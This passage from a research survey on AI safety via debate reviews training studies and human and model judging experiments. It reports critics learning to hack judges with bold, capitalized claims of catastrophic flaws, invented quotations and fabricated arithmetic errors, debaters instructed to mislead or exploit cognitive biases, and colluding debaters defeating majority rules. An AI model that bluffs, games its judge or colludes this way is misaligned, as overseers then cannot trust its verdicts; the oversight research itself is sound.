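In preliminary runs where Kenton and colleagues did not limit the length of Bob's critiques, the critiques grew much longer and Bob won on almost every problem. The judge tended to favor longer text, and Bob had learned to exploit this. He also had the advantage of speaking second, because he could adapt his critique to a finished solution while Alice had to write one that would survive anything he might say. Her accuracy collapsed, as one would expect when correct and wrong solutions both receive almost no reward.

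Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words prevented the collapse, and Alice reached a similar peak accuracy under each. Bob still behaved poorly. He pointed out real gaps in Alice's reasoning but also quibbled about ambiguous wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. With 150 words he became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the game, although Alice's accuracy held up. In their post, Kenton and colleagues describe critiques in bold type and capital letters that claimed a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw and demanded a verdict against Alice. They believe some form of judge hacking is probably the default outcome of debate training unless the developer restricts the players.

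The limit may also keep Bob from explaining a subtle error well enough for the judge to understand it. The experiments did not measure this effect, but accuracy was similar at all three limits, which suggests the effect was small for these problems. A critic can often state the decisive mistake in such a problem in one sentence ("you divided by x, which may be zero"), but might need several paragraphs to show that a conclusion in a long research report does not follow.

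A concurrent study by Wells and colleagues (2026) had a less favorable result. According to Kenton and colleagues, it also trained a proposer and a critic on mathematics with a weaker judge. The proposer's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections, and this hacking got worse during training. The proposer can keep improving while the judge's verdicts become less reliable if spurious objections take about as many votes from correct solutions as from wrong ones.

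The models and tasks also differed. Wells and colleagues used Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, which already solved most of their easier problems, and the judging was nearly as good as it could get from the start. Kenton and colleagues think this is why the Wells team limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The Kenton team's Bob had to write short critiques but could reason privately without a length limit.

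These differences probably made bluffing more attractive in the study by Wells and colleagues. If 90% of solutions are correct, a critic that raises only real errors can win at most 10% of debates, so learning to object falsely can raise its win rate much more than learning to find errors. A critic with little room to reason will also miss some of the real errors. But no experiment has varied only problem difficulty or only the length of the critic's reasoning, so nobody knows how much each contributes.

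### Freezing one side

A developer might avoid these problems by keeping the critic fixed. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues found that training with a frozen critic did no better than training without one, and sometimes did worse. They conclude that Bob has to train along with Alice. The evidence is thin, since they report the result in one sentence, without accuracies or details of the critics.

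One plausible reason for the result is that a frozen critic is a fixed opponent, like the Alice in the matrix game who only made bold claims, so a proposer may learn a strategy that works only against that opponent. Such strategies can also carry over easily from one problem to another. Kenton and colleagues found signs of this when they trained on a fifth of their data. Training on correct answers generalized much worse to new problems, while training to please the judge lost less. They suggest that the judge may make the same exploitable errors on many questions, while mathematical skills are more specific. A frozen Bob may have similar weaknesses.

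The best-of-n experiments by Arcadia Alignment seem to contradict this, because strengthening the critic did not improve accuracy significantly beyond the effect of having a critic. But their method selects solutions separately for each question, so the proposer cannot learn a trick on one problem and use it on the next. Arcadia Alignment lists this as a limitation and notes that full training might favor tricks that work on any question. A frozen critic could therefore be good enough for choosing among existing answers and still fail against a proposer that has thousands of training steps to learn the critic's weaknesses.

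Kenton and colleagues also tried the reverse, freezing Alice and training Bob with access to the correct answers. Bob learned to classify her solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but he improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. A critic that can recognize errors may still struggle to convince the judge of them, perhaps because the judge's votes are too noisy or because it rarely changes its first opinion. Bringing the judge to the correct verdict was also harder than Bob's usual task, since he had to defend Alice when she was right as well as refute her when she was wrong.

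*Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) compares training Qwen2.5-7B to critique a fixed set of solutions with training it to critique new ones that it generates during training. When the model trained on both solving and critiquing, the new solutions made it better at both. When it trained only on critiquing, the new solutions led to severe reward hacking, and the fixed set worked much better. This may be because the same model writes the solutions and the critiques, so training on critiques alone can also change the solutions, without any reward for solving the problems correctly. The experiment did not involve a debate before a judge, but it suggests that a partner that is updated during training is useful only if it is also rewarded for its own work.

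### Weakening the judge

To test a less capable judge, Kenton and colleagues switched off the judge's reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than fifty words, so it was unlikely to solve the problems on its own. Without a critic, Alice hacked this judge faster than the standard one. Adding a critique slowed the decline in MCC, and letting Alice write a rebuttal slowed it further. Alice's accuracy was also lowest without a critic, higher with a critique, and highest when she could write a rebuttal.

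With a rebuttal, the weakened judge trained Alice to nearly the same accuracy as the standard judge did without one. The weakened judge's MCC started lower but declined at about the same rate. Kenton and colleagues suggest the rate of decline may matter more than the level. A judge that makes a steady number of errors provides a weak but usable signal, while a falling MCC means the debaters are learning to exploit those errors.

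The transcripts were less encouraging. Against the weakened judge, Bob mostly bluffed, inventing quotations from Alice's solution and falsely claiming that she had misread the problem, and the judge was easy to sway. Alice's rebuttals used bold type, capital letters and accusations, but they still seemed to draw the judge's attention back to the mathematics.

The rebuttal made no difference with the standard judge in preliminary runs, where one critique already kept MCC stable. Elasky and colleagues found that removing rebuttals barely changed the judge's verdicts, but their untrained critics seldom raised false objections. A rebuttal is probably more useful once training has taught the critic to bluff and the judge can't detect the bluffs without help.

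The weakened judge was the same model with its reasoning restricted, so the experiment shows what happens when a judge reasons less carefully. A judge from another model family might have different weaknesses for the debaters to find.

### Instructing the players to mislead

Kenton and colleagues then told Alice to give wrong final answers. At first she mostly complied, making unexplained leaps of logic and giving answers that did not follow from her own work. She sometimes revealed the instruction, writing in one case that she was supposed to give a wrong answer. Training soon overrode the instruction because correct solutions won more votes, and her accuracy recovered to about the same peak as under the normal prompt.

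This happened with and without Bob. With the weakened judge, Alice alone spent about the first 20% of training learning to ignore the instruction, and then began to hack the judge. The hacking was much less severe when an honestly prompted Bob was present.

In another test with the weakened judge, the researchers told Bob to mislead by attacking correct solutions and defending wrong ones. Training should discourage him from defending wrong solutions, because that loses him votes, but attacking correct ones can win him votes. Late in training, Bob was inventing arithmetic errors and the judge was believing him. The judge's verdicts were worse than when Bob was prompted normally, although Alice's accuracy peaked at about the same level.

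This is not strong evidence that debate would correct a dishonest model, because a prompt is a mild form of misalignment. The prompted model has no goal of its own that conflicts with winning. Kenton and colleagues point out that debate gives an accurate signal only if both players try as hard as they can to win. If Alice and Bob already shared a goal that conflicted with the developer's, they could agree on false answers and the judge would hear no objection. The researchers rely on starting with models that do not collude and on rewards that discourage collusion.

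### Opponents from other checkpoints

In self-play, a steady win rate is hard to interpret because Alice and Bob may be improving at the same pace. Kenton and colleagues therefore used cross-play between checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training. They matched each Alice with the Bob from the same point and with the Bobs from 5% of the training run earlier and later.

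Later versions of Alice won more often against the same Bob during about the first 40% of training, and later versions of Bob won more often against the same Alice during about the first 25%. After that, neither improved consistently. The researchers saw no clear sign of cycling, in which each new strategy beats the last but loses to an older one. Alice's accuracy also leveled off at around 40% of training, so both measures suggest that learning had mostly stopped.

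That is weaker than evidence of an equilibrium, because all of these opponents came from nearby points in one training run and had probably learned similar critiques. A Bob trained separately, or trained further against a fixed Alice, might find a weakness that none of them had found. The safety argument of Buhl and colleagues would require a test against such a Bob.

### When training fails to start

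The theorems about prover-estimator debate assume that training brings both players close to their best strategies. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tested whether small models could learn to play the game. They started the prover and the estimator from the same one-billion-parameter Llama model but trained them separately. The task used long reading passages with multiple-choice questions. Larger models, standing in for the human judge, decided whether the prover's subclaims were true.

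The estimator trained after every round of debates and the prover after every fifth, in line with the theory that the estimator should adapt more often. Training reduced the estimator's Brier score, the squared difference between its stated probability and the truth (1 or 0), but only by making the worst spikes rarer. Its accuracy stayed near 60% with no clear upward trend.

The prover hardly changed. Its average reward stayed mostly negative, and its KL divergence from the starting model, which measures how far its responses had shifted, stayed almost flat. Guan and Hou acknowledge that a frozen prover would probably have done about as well. Models with three and eight billion parameters did not learn reliably either, and the largest took four days to run 120 rounds.

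In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator put nearly every probability close to 0.5. A prover cannot learn to expose inconsistent probabilities if its subclaims do not fit together.

Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what gradient-based training can learn, and say that it is not just a matter of scale, but their evidence does not establish this. They also list small models, short debates and unreliable verdicts on subclaims among the likely causes. The prover had only about 20 updates in 100 rounds and barely changed from its starting point, so the experiment cannot show where the protocol's incentives would have led it. The study does show that the right rewards are not enough to get a model to learn the game. It did not test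 obfuscated arguments.

The training studies differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Model trained | Task | Source of reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arnesen and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | Questions about a hidden story | Judge fine-tuned on human verdicts | Judge accuracy rose by four points |
| Kenton and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Difficult competition mathematics | Weaker frozen judge, with word limits for the critic | Accuracy rose and lasted, and MCC stayed stable |
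| Wells and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Mathematics the model had mostly mastered | Weaker judge | Accuracy rose, but judge hacking got worse |
| Guan and Hou | Llama 1B to 8B | Questions about long passages | Larger models' verdicts on subclaims | No reliable learning |

Model ability probably explains much of the contrast between the last study and the other three. A model must sometimes produce usable arguments before training can reinforce them. Arnesen and colleagues also used a small model, but they first trained it on transcripts of debates by people and by GPT-4, so it could already argue competently. Guan and Hou had no comparable step and recommend that future work establish coherent subclaims and a well-calibrated estimator before training the two together.

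### Removing the partner after training

Some models that train with partners still need partners after training. Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *MADA-RL*, using peer-discussion debate, which has no judge. They trained three generators to answer mathematics questions and three critics to read those answers and write better ones. All six used the same model of about 1.5 billion parameters, with a small set of extra trained parameters for each role. An answer checker supplied the rewards.

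The critics' training compared their results with the generators'. If a critic's answer is correct, R is 1, and otherwise it is 0. If g is the share of generators that were right, then the signal used to train the critic, leaving aside a small adjustment for length, is

A = 2(R − g)

A critic gets 2 if it is right when all three generators are wrong, 0 if it is right when they are all right, and −2 if it is wrong when they are all right. Pulici and colleagues intended this reward to teach critics to correct mistakes. However, g is the same whatever the critic answers to a given question, so subtracting it does not change the average update in the simplest kind of policy-gradient training. Replacing this reward with the usual one lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, which was not statistically significant.

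Pulici and colleagues tested how much the trained models relied on one another by comparing the full discussion with the generators answering alone. They made the same comparison for the original model and for other versions of it, including DeepScaleR, which other developers had trained as a single model on more data.

| Model | Accuracy with discussion | Accuracy alone | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
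| Original model | 39.9% | 36.1% | 3.8 points |
| MADA-RL | 41.9% | 36.7% | 5.2 points |
| DeepScaleR | 44.3% | 39.3% | 5.0 points |

MADA-RL training improved accuracy by 2.0 points when the models worked together but by only 0.6 points, about 70% less, when they worked alone. Pulici and colleagues conclude that their models rely more on debate than the other models do.

The results support this only weakly. Without partners, MADA-RL lost 1.4 points more than the original model, with a standard error of about 0.7 if the two measurements are independent. DeepScaleR, which was never trained for discussion, lost nearly as much. Removing the partners also reduces the computation from six responses per question to one, and Pulici and colleagues did not compare the discussion with a vote among six independent answers. Using copies of one model for all the generators, and copies of another for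 all the critics, lowered the score by just 0.6 points, which was not significant. The trained models may depend on having partners without depending much on which ones they have.

The debate training at Google DeepMind avoids this kind of loss by design. Alice writes her solution before Bob says anything, and the accuracy figures measure only that solution. Removing Bob after training therefore doesn't change the figures, but it does remove the check on new answers. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a developer who wants this check could sometimes run the full debate during use, with models already trained for it. Bob's objections would then affect real decisions, and the bluffing that did little harm in training could cause the judge to reject good work.

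## Replacing the judge with a person, another model or a panel

Whether a bluff works depends on the judge. A developer might change judges because a cheaper model becomes available, because the debaters have learned to exploit the old judge, or because a decision is important enough to need a person. The new judge will also make mistakes, possibly different ones, so accuracy measured with one judge is weak evidence of accuracy with another.

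Kenton and colleagues (2024) read 24 debates that their strongest judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had decided wrongly. In 11 of the 12 debates on a logic task, the judge had made a logical error, often after the losing debater had correctly identified the flaw in its opponent's argument. Human judges seem to make different mistakes. When Khan and colleagues reviewed wrong verdicts by human judges, they counted 25 debates in which the judge had misread the exchange or missed key evidence, and only two in which the judge had made an invalid leap of logic. The two studies also used different tasks, so the judges may not account for all of the difference. Still, a better debater would have done little to help Gemini in debates where the transcript already contained the right objection.

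Changing a judge's instructions can matter as much as changing the judge. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested how well 16 small models could tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. Telling Llama 3.1 8B to be lenient lowered its accuracy from 86.8% to 76.6%, while the same instruction changed Qwen3-14B's accuracy by only 0.1 points. Kenton and colleagues (2026) likewise made the weakened judge they used in training by restricting an existing model's reasoning.

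### People and models judging the same debates

Carro and colleagues compared human and model judges directly. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement over three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. Each judge chose a statement and gave a confidence level, then read the debate and answered again.

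Each topic also had a general false belief that made the false statements more plausible. For example, someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed will probably accept that American policy toward them concerned only exploratory research. About half the judges started with the false belief and half with the true one, so the experiment could measure how often debate corrected people and how often it misled them.

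The researchers divided 507 online participants among five conditions. Among those who judged a debate alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). In assigned consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The size of the benefit is uncertain. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 after it. The final figure has a margin of error of about ten points, so it is not clearly better than guessing. The group also started well below 50%, and if some participants guessed both times, their second guesses would have tended to raise the average toward 50%. Two other groups, both of which started close to 50%, read a debate and then discussed it with others. Their accuracy rose by 11.0 and 3.8 points between reading the debate and discussing it, and neither rise was significant after correction for multiple tests. The average gain across the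 three groups is about ten points, which is probably a better estimate than the first group's sixteen.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether people who had read one debate would do better on a different question about the same topic. Accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% after it, but the result was not significantly better than chance. They suggest that the benefit carries over, but the data are also compatible with no benefit.

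The model judges answered under two conditions. In one, they relied on their existing knowledge. In the other, their instructions gave them a true or false general belief about the topic, which brought their starting accuracy close to 50%. An asterisk marks a change significant at the 5% level.

| Judge | Using its own knowledge | With an assigned belief |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% → 90.4%* | 51.5% → 52.5% |
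| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.8% | 53.8% → 60.9%* |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 52.5% → 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 50.3% → 60.1%* |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 52.3% → 50.8% |

The title *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* overstates these results. A judge that starts at 85% accuracy cannot gain 16 points. GPT-5.2's errors fell by 37%, compared with 28% for the human group. When the models started near 50%, as people did, two of the five improved significantly. Claude Sonnet 4's decline from 85.3% may be due to chance (p = 0.068).

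Some judges got worse, however, which limited room for improvement cannot explain. Carro and colleagues also tested three small open models, and all three became less accurate when they used their own knowledge. Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, the only significant decline. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may work best when the judge is neither too close to the debaters in ability nor too far behind them. But they did not vary the gap directly, and people did benefit, though they were presumably the furthest behind.

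Assigning beliefs also makes the results harder to interpret. The instructions told the models to answer from an assigned perspective but to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons, so a model that kept its false belief may have been unpersuaded or may have been playing its assigned role. With the false belief, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% after debate but rose from 11% to 21% after consultancy. With the true belief, its accuracy rose slightly after debate and fell from 92% to 75% after consultancy. Debate seems to have given this judge arguments for whatever it already believed, while consultancy moved it away from its assigned belief in both cases.

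People and models most likely differed because the models already knew many of the facts. People learned new facts from the debate, whereas a model assigned a false belief had to abandon an instruction. This resembles the earlier experiments with hidden articles, where much of debate's advantage came from passing information to the judge. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves without having experts check them, and the questions required knowledge more than long chains of reasoning. The experiment therefore gives some reason to use human judges on unfamiliar factual claims, but little evidence about which judge would do better on a difficult proof or program.

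### Debaters who exploit human biases

Unlike Opus 4.5 in the previous study, one debater in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) was specifically instructed to manipulate the judges. The debates were about four detective stories. One model accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Each side gave an opening account of the facts, an argument and a rebuttal. Participants who had not read the story then had to choose the culprit based on the debate.

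The researchers then rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal to exploit one of four biases:

- **Anchoring** is the tendency to give too much weight to information that comes first.
- **Verbosity bias** is a preference for longer answers.
- **Fallacy oversight** means accepting faulty reasoning, such as a false choice between two options.
- **Pro-jargon bias** means trusting technical or professional-sounding language even when it adds nothing.

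They applied each technique to the side accusing the culprit in some debates and to the side accusing the innocent suspect in others. There were 68 debates in total, including four unaltered ones for comparison. After exclusions, 369 people remained, each of whom had judged one debate.

The manipulation moved verdicts toward the side using it by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). An honest debater that would normally win half its debates would therefore win about 59% when it used one of these techniques and 41% when its opponent did. Estimates for individual techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity, but none was statistically significant, and the study could not show that any technique worked better than another. The verbose speeches also contained an additional supporting reason, so their effect may not have come from length alone.

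Two features of the design probably made the effect larger. First, Liu and colleagues tested every manipulated debate on six model judges and kept it only if at least one changed its verdict toward the manipulated side and none changed the other way. The 8.6 points therefore come from debates in which the manipulation had already worked on a model. Second, they rewrote one side's speeches but left the other side's unchanged. The opponent's rebuttal answered the original argument, so it could not point out the fallacy or the empty jargon. Debate depends on such replies, but the experiment shows how people respond to manipulation that goes unanswered.

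Participants were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to speaking order. However, each story was argued in only one order, with the culprit's accuser speaking first in two stories and second in the other two. The difference could also arise if the innocent suspects looked guiltier in the stories where the accuser spoke second. Testing each story in both orders, as Carro and colleagues did with their debates, would separate the two explanations.

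When asked only after giving their verdicts, 30% of participants correctly identified the manipulated side. They had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing manipulation may help people resist it, but people may also be more likely to call a speech biased if they have already rejected it. Telling judges to focus on physical evidence might also help, though nobody has tested this. Participants who focused on it when they explained their verdicts were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others.

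The debaters used these techniques because Liu and colleagues told them to. Models can also learn similar habits by training against a model judge, as they did in the Google DeepMind experiments, where they used bold type and made false claims of catastrophic errors. No one has run the corresponding experiment with human judges. In self-play, both sides would probably learn the same techniques. The effects might then cancel out, or the evidence might become harder to find.

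### Judges who know what the model thinks

A judge may also be biased before the debate starts, because the person checking a capable model will often have seen its answer and will know that the model is usually right. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects people who try to verify an answer by themselves.

The researchers gave 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Participants first estimated the probability that each answer was right. They then saw GPT-4's answer, which they knew was right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received a list of questions from GPT-4 to guide their research.

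The guidance did not help. Participants who received it were right 73% of the time and the others 74%, while GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. After hours of research, both groups did about as well as if they had accepted every answer. Their confidence in GPT-4's answer increased after the research even when the answer was wrong, though by less than when it was right. Several participants said they trusted the model more because they had found nothing to contradict it.

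Finding no objection to an answer is some evidence for it if the search was likely to turn one up, but here that was often not the case. GPT-4 was wrong on 12 of the questions, and experts judged that only 39% of its research suggestions for those 12 would lead a nonexpert in a useful direction. Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favor information that supports an existing belief. The evidence available online may also have been misleading on the questions GPT-4 got wrong, which would raise confidence even without any bias.

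They also reexamined an influential 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a language model did better than either the people or the model alone. On factual questions, participants who answered correctly had exchanged fewer messages with the model than those who answered wrongly, and accuracy was highest among those who exchanged none. This fits a strategy of answering when you know and otherwise accepting the model's answer. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30 of 100 questions, and the model is right about 24 of those 30 and 51 of the other 70. The model alone gets 75 and the pair gets 81, even though the person never found an error by examining an argument. As models improve, people will know fewer answers that the model does not, and the advantage will disappear.

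A debate might counter this bias by supplying the contradiction that the freelancers failed to find. The study tested this only in a preliminary experiment with a weaker model. Participants chatted with the model, and some first read one argument for each answer. Accuracy was 73% with these short debates, 69% without them and 75% for the model alone. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which any oversight method had outperformed open consultancy with human judges and a frontier model. The experiment by Carro and colleagues is not such a test, because it used assigned consultancy.

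### Allowing for systematic error

A protocol that tolerates some bias is an alternative to finding an unbiased judge. Buhl and colleagues' safety argument requires a limit on systematic error in human judgments, but they say nobody yet knows how low that limit must be. In a post for UK AISI, Irving proposes a way to build such a limit into the debate.

The proposal assumes that people answer at most a fraction ε of questions wrongly, and that no one knows which ones. Bob, who is trying to refute Alice's claim, may declare the human answers to up to a fraction ε of all questions unreliable and replace them with whatever he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that would survive any set of errors within that limit. The rule protects against errors that all point the same way, which would not average out if the judge asked more people.

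Suppose Alice claims that most of 100 studies support a treatment, and people judge that 60 do. If ε is 5% of the 100 questions in the debate, Bob can reverse five of those 60 answers, and Alice still wins by 55 to 45. But if ε is 5% of a million questions of the kind people ordinarily answer, Bob can reverse up to 50,000 answers. He can then defeat Alice by reversing just ten of the 60, because a 50–50 split is not a majority.

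Irving regards the choice between these two sets of questions as an open problem. People may be reliable on ordinary questions, but trained debaters could steer toward unusual ones that people nearly always get wrong. Measuring errors on the questions that come up in debate avoids this, but the developer then has to show that people are reliable on those unusual questions too. A commenter raised the related worry that Bob could reject every answer relevant to one claim, because those answers would be a tiny fraction of the whole.

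In practice, Bob also cannot write down in advance which of a vast number of answers he rejects. Irving suggests taking a snapshot of Bob, called Cliff, and asking Cliff about each answer as it comes up, restoring the snapshot every time. Sampling other questions would show whether Cliff rejects too many answers. However, Cliff would need to have a consistent policy worked out before the debate, which could be very hard.

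The same commenter asked how anyone could measure ε without knowing the right answers. One reply was to compare ordinary judgments with those of larger, more expert teams that take more time. Another was to raise ε until the protocol can no longer do useful work and then lower it slightly. The second method finds the largest allowance for error that still leaves the protocol useful, but people may make more errors than that.

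### How much a panel can help

Buhl and colleagues also suggest looking for the right number and type of judges. Suppose three judges are each right 70% of the time and make their errors independently. A majority vote is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

If three judges are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority vote is right 78.4% of the time, and seven such judges would reach 87.4%. If the three judges always make the same errors, the panel stays at 70%.

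Most panels fall somewhere between these cases. If ρ is the correlation between any two judges' errors, then the average of n verdicts varies as much as the average of a smaller number of independent ones. This effective number of judges is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.3, three judges are equivalent to 1.9 independent ones and seven to 2.5. As the panel grows, this effective number rises toward a limit of 1/ρ, or about 3.3. It describes how much the vote share varies, but it is not enough to determine the accuracy of a majority verdict, which also depends on the pattern of errors.

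Judges' errors can be correlated even if the judges don't influence one another. Suppose that on three-quarters of questions each judge is right 90% of the time, and on the remaining quarter, where most people share a misconception, each is right 10% of the time. Each judge is then right 70% of the time overall. The correlation between any two judges' errors is 0.57, so three judges are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. A majority of three is right 97.2% of the time on the first kind of question and 2.8% on the second, or 73.6% overall. Adding more judges raises this toward 75% but never above it.

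On the difficult quarter, the panel does worse than a single judge, who is right 10% of the time. This matters in training because debaters have a reason to look for claims that most judges get wrong. A panel helps against a trick that works on a minority of its members, but it makes a trick that works on most of them more likely to succeed.

Laddha and colleagues measured how much a panel of models gains over a single judge. Their best single judge, Phi-4, was right in 89.55% of cases. They took the five best judges and tried all ten possible panels of three. The best panel scored 89.61%, a gain of 0.06 percentage points, and used about three times the computation. The worst panel scored 88.82%. If the three judges in the best panel had erred independently, a majority would have been right about 97% of the time.

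Two of those three judges were versions of Phi-4, which may partly explain the overlap. Some of the shared errors may also have been mistakes in the automatic marking, which would count correct judges as wrong. The judges could compare each solution with a reference answer, which made the task easier than judging a debate. The study shows that different models can share most of their errors, but the size of the gain may not carry over to debate.

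Judges on a panel can disagree because they notice different things, which a vote can combine, or because their verdicts are mostly noise, so disagreement does not necessarily make a panel reliable. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) used a jury of models to evaluate 60 debates between different models, and only 38.3% of the jury's decisions were unanimous. The researchers considered this poor reliability and based their main conclusions on other evidence.

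### Panels that vote and panels that talk

Carro and colleagues tested panels of people by combining individual verdicts they had already collected. With a simple majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by the judges' stated confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest accuracy that human judges reached in the study. Both gains were significant (p = 0.028).

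Most of that improvement came from reading the debate. Individual judges in the same pool were right 61.3% of the time after reading it, so majority voting added about one point and weighting by confidence added about three more. Three independent judges with that accuracy would reach 66.7% by majority vote. The gain from weighting is uncertain because the percentages are consistent with a sample of 72 groups, in which case the gain would be two correct verdicts.

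Confidence did give some indication of accuracy. Among human judges who were at least 85% confident after the debate, 75.0% were right, although they made up only 27.6% of the pool. UK AISI's research agenda lists as an open question whether giving more weight to confident raters would improve training. Doing so could reward debaters for making judges confident. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, consultancy raised people's confidence without making them more accurate.

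Discussion after the debate did not improve people's accuracy, which was 63.0% before they talked to one another and 62.2% afterward. In another condition, each participant discussed the question with two models that argued for opposite answers. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, but the increase was not significant.

When panels of models judged, no method significantly improved on their accuracy before the debate. The accuracy of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 went from 50.5% to 53.8% with majority voting and from 52.5% to 55.3% with weighted voting. Seven judges did not do significantly better than three.

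The design made it hard to detect any benefit from larger panels. Carro and colleagues assigned each judge a true or false general belief. In half the panels, judges with the true belief had a majority of one, and in the other half those with the false belief did. If every judge kept to its assigned belief, majority voting would be right half the time with three judges, seven or any other odd number. The result illustrates what happens when a majority shares an error, but it provides little evidence about panels of models whose mistakes arise naturally.

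When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 acting as judges had to reach a consensus through discussion, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Judges in the minority gave in 53.8% of the time, while those in the majority changed their answers 5.1% of the time. Even when judges were free to disagree, 25.8% of minority judges who started with the right answer abandoned it, while 17.7% of those who started with the wrong answer switched to the right one. The judges who started with the right answer had been more confident before the discussion. Laddha and colleagues also found that discussion among model judges lowered accuracy in every configuration they tried. They suggest that a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" gives the judges little to discuss, so a confident wrong answer can spread.

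Panels that mixed five different models did better. With seven judges, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, and judges in the minority were now more likely to move toward the right answer than away from it. The same judges had scored 61.3% before the debate, so half of this gain made up for a drop after it. Each judge in the mixed panels also had a different demographic persona, so the improvement may have come from the personas, the models or both. Carro and colleagues did not test whether diversity also helps when judges vote without discussion.

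A unanimous verdict can also be a sign that something is wrong. Dewan's *When Consensus Acquits* distinguishes two ways of capturing a human court or committee: forcing its members to agree, and filling enough seats to control the outcome while the others dissent. The best defense against forced agreement is to treat consensus as suspicious. A panel of copies of one model is closer to the second case if the copies share a flaw, because adding a few different judges will not change the verdict while the copies hold a majority.

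Carro and colleagues designed their panels partly to test an argument that Voudouris, Witte and Akata make in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). As Carro and colleagues report it, the argument is that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that a diverse jury might reduce this risk. But if the jurors share a bias, a majority vote preserves it and a larger jury does not help. Voudouris and his co-authors also stress that good average accuracy is not enough, because a jury has to withstand the worst claims a debater could find.

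None of the panel experiments tests that requirement. The debaters in the study by Carro and colleagues had to defend statements chosen in advance, and the solutions in the study by Laddha and colleagues came from models and were not meant to fool anyone. A direct test would train debaters against a panel, replace it with a similarly accurate panel of different models or people, and measure how many of the debaters' false claims the new panel still accepts.

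## Adding a third debater or critic

A developer who fears that one critic will miss a flaw could add a second. The second critic might find what the first overlooked, but it might also repeat the first critic's mistake or side with a dishonest proposer. The outcome depends on how the developer rewards the participants and whether they work separately.

### Three players have no guaranteed share

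The minimax guarantee that protects a debater when its opponent changes covers only two players. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern described a simple game that shows why in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). Three players each secretly name one of the others. If two name each other, they split a prize of 1 and the third gets nothing. If no two do, each gets a third. (In the original the loser pays the other two, which changes the scale of the payoffs but not the strategy.)

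If all three choose at random, there are eight equally likely combinations. Alice belongs to a pair in four of them, and two produce no pair, so she averages 4/8 × 1/2 + 2/8 × 1/3 = 1/3. But if Bob and Carol name each other, Alice gets nothing whatever she does, so the most she can guarantee by herself is zero.

An equilibrium does not protect Alice either. Suppose Alice and Bob name each other while Carol names Bob. None of them can gain by switching alone, and Alice earns 1/2. If a developer then replaces Bob with a model that names Carol, Alice's payoff drops to zero even though she changed nothing.

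Suppose three debaters answer a question, the judge accepts any answer that two of them support, and the supporters split the reward. Two liars who back each other then earn the same reward as two honest debaters would, and an honest debater without a partner earns nothing.

A more discerning judge gives the debaters some reason to be honest. Suppose an answer with two supporters wins 90% of the time if it is true and 70% if it is false. Carol then earns 0.45 on average by joining honest Alice, but only 0.35 by joining dishonest Bob. However, if Carol and Bob share a goal that the developer doesn't know about, she may accept the smaller reward and join him, leaving Alice with a 30% chance of winning. Copies of one model might also side together without communicating, because they are likely to make the same choice.

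A developer can avoid the three-player game by running two separate debates about the same program. In one, Bob argues against the proposer, and his reward depends only on the verdict in that debate. In the other, Carol does the same without seeing Bob's debate. Each debate has two players with opposed rewards, so each critic has the minimax guarantee again.

### One honest prover among several

In one setting studied in research on outsourced computing, adding participants helps, and they gain nothing by colluding. A client too weak to run a long program sends it to several servers, any of which may lie about the result. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011), in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, gave a protocol that always finds the correct answer if at least one server is honest. The journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), includes a working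 prototype for Windows programs.

The protocol relies on hashes, which are short fingerprints of data. In practice, nobody can find different data with the same fingerprint. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (Nehab and Teixeira, 2022) describes the search for a disputed step roughly as follows.

1. Each server runs the program and sends the referee a hash of the machine's entire final state. If all the hashes match, the referee accepts the result.
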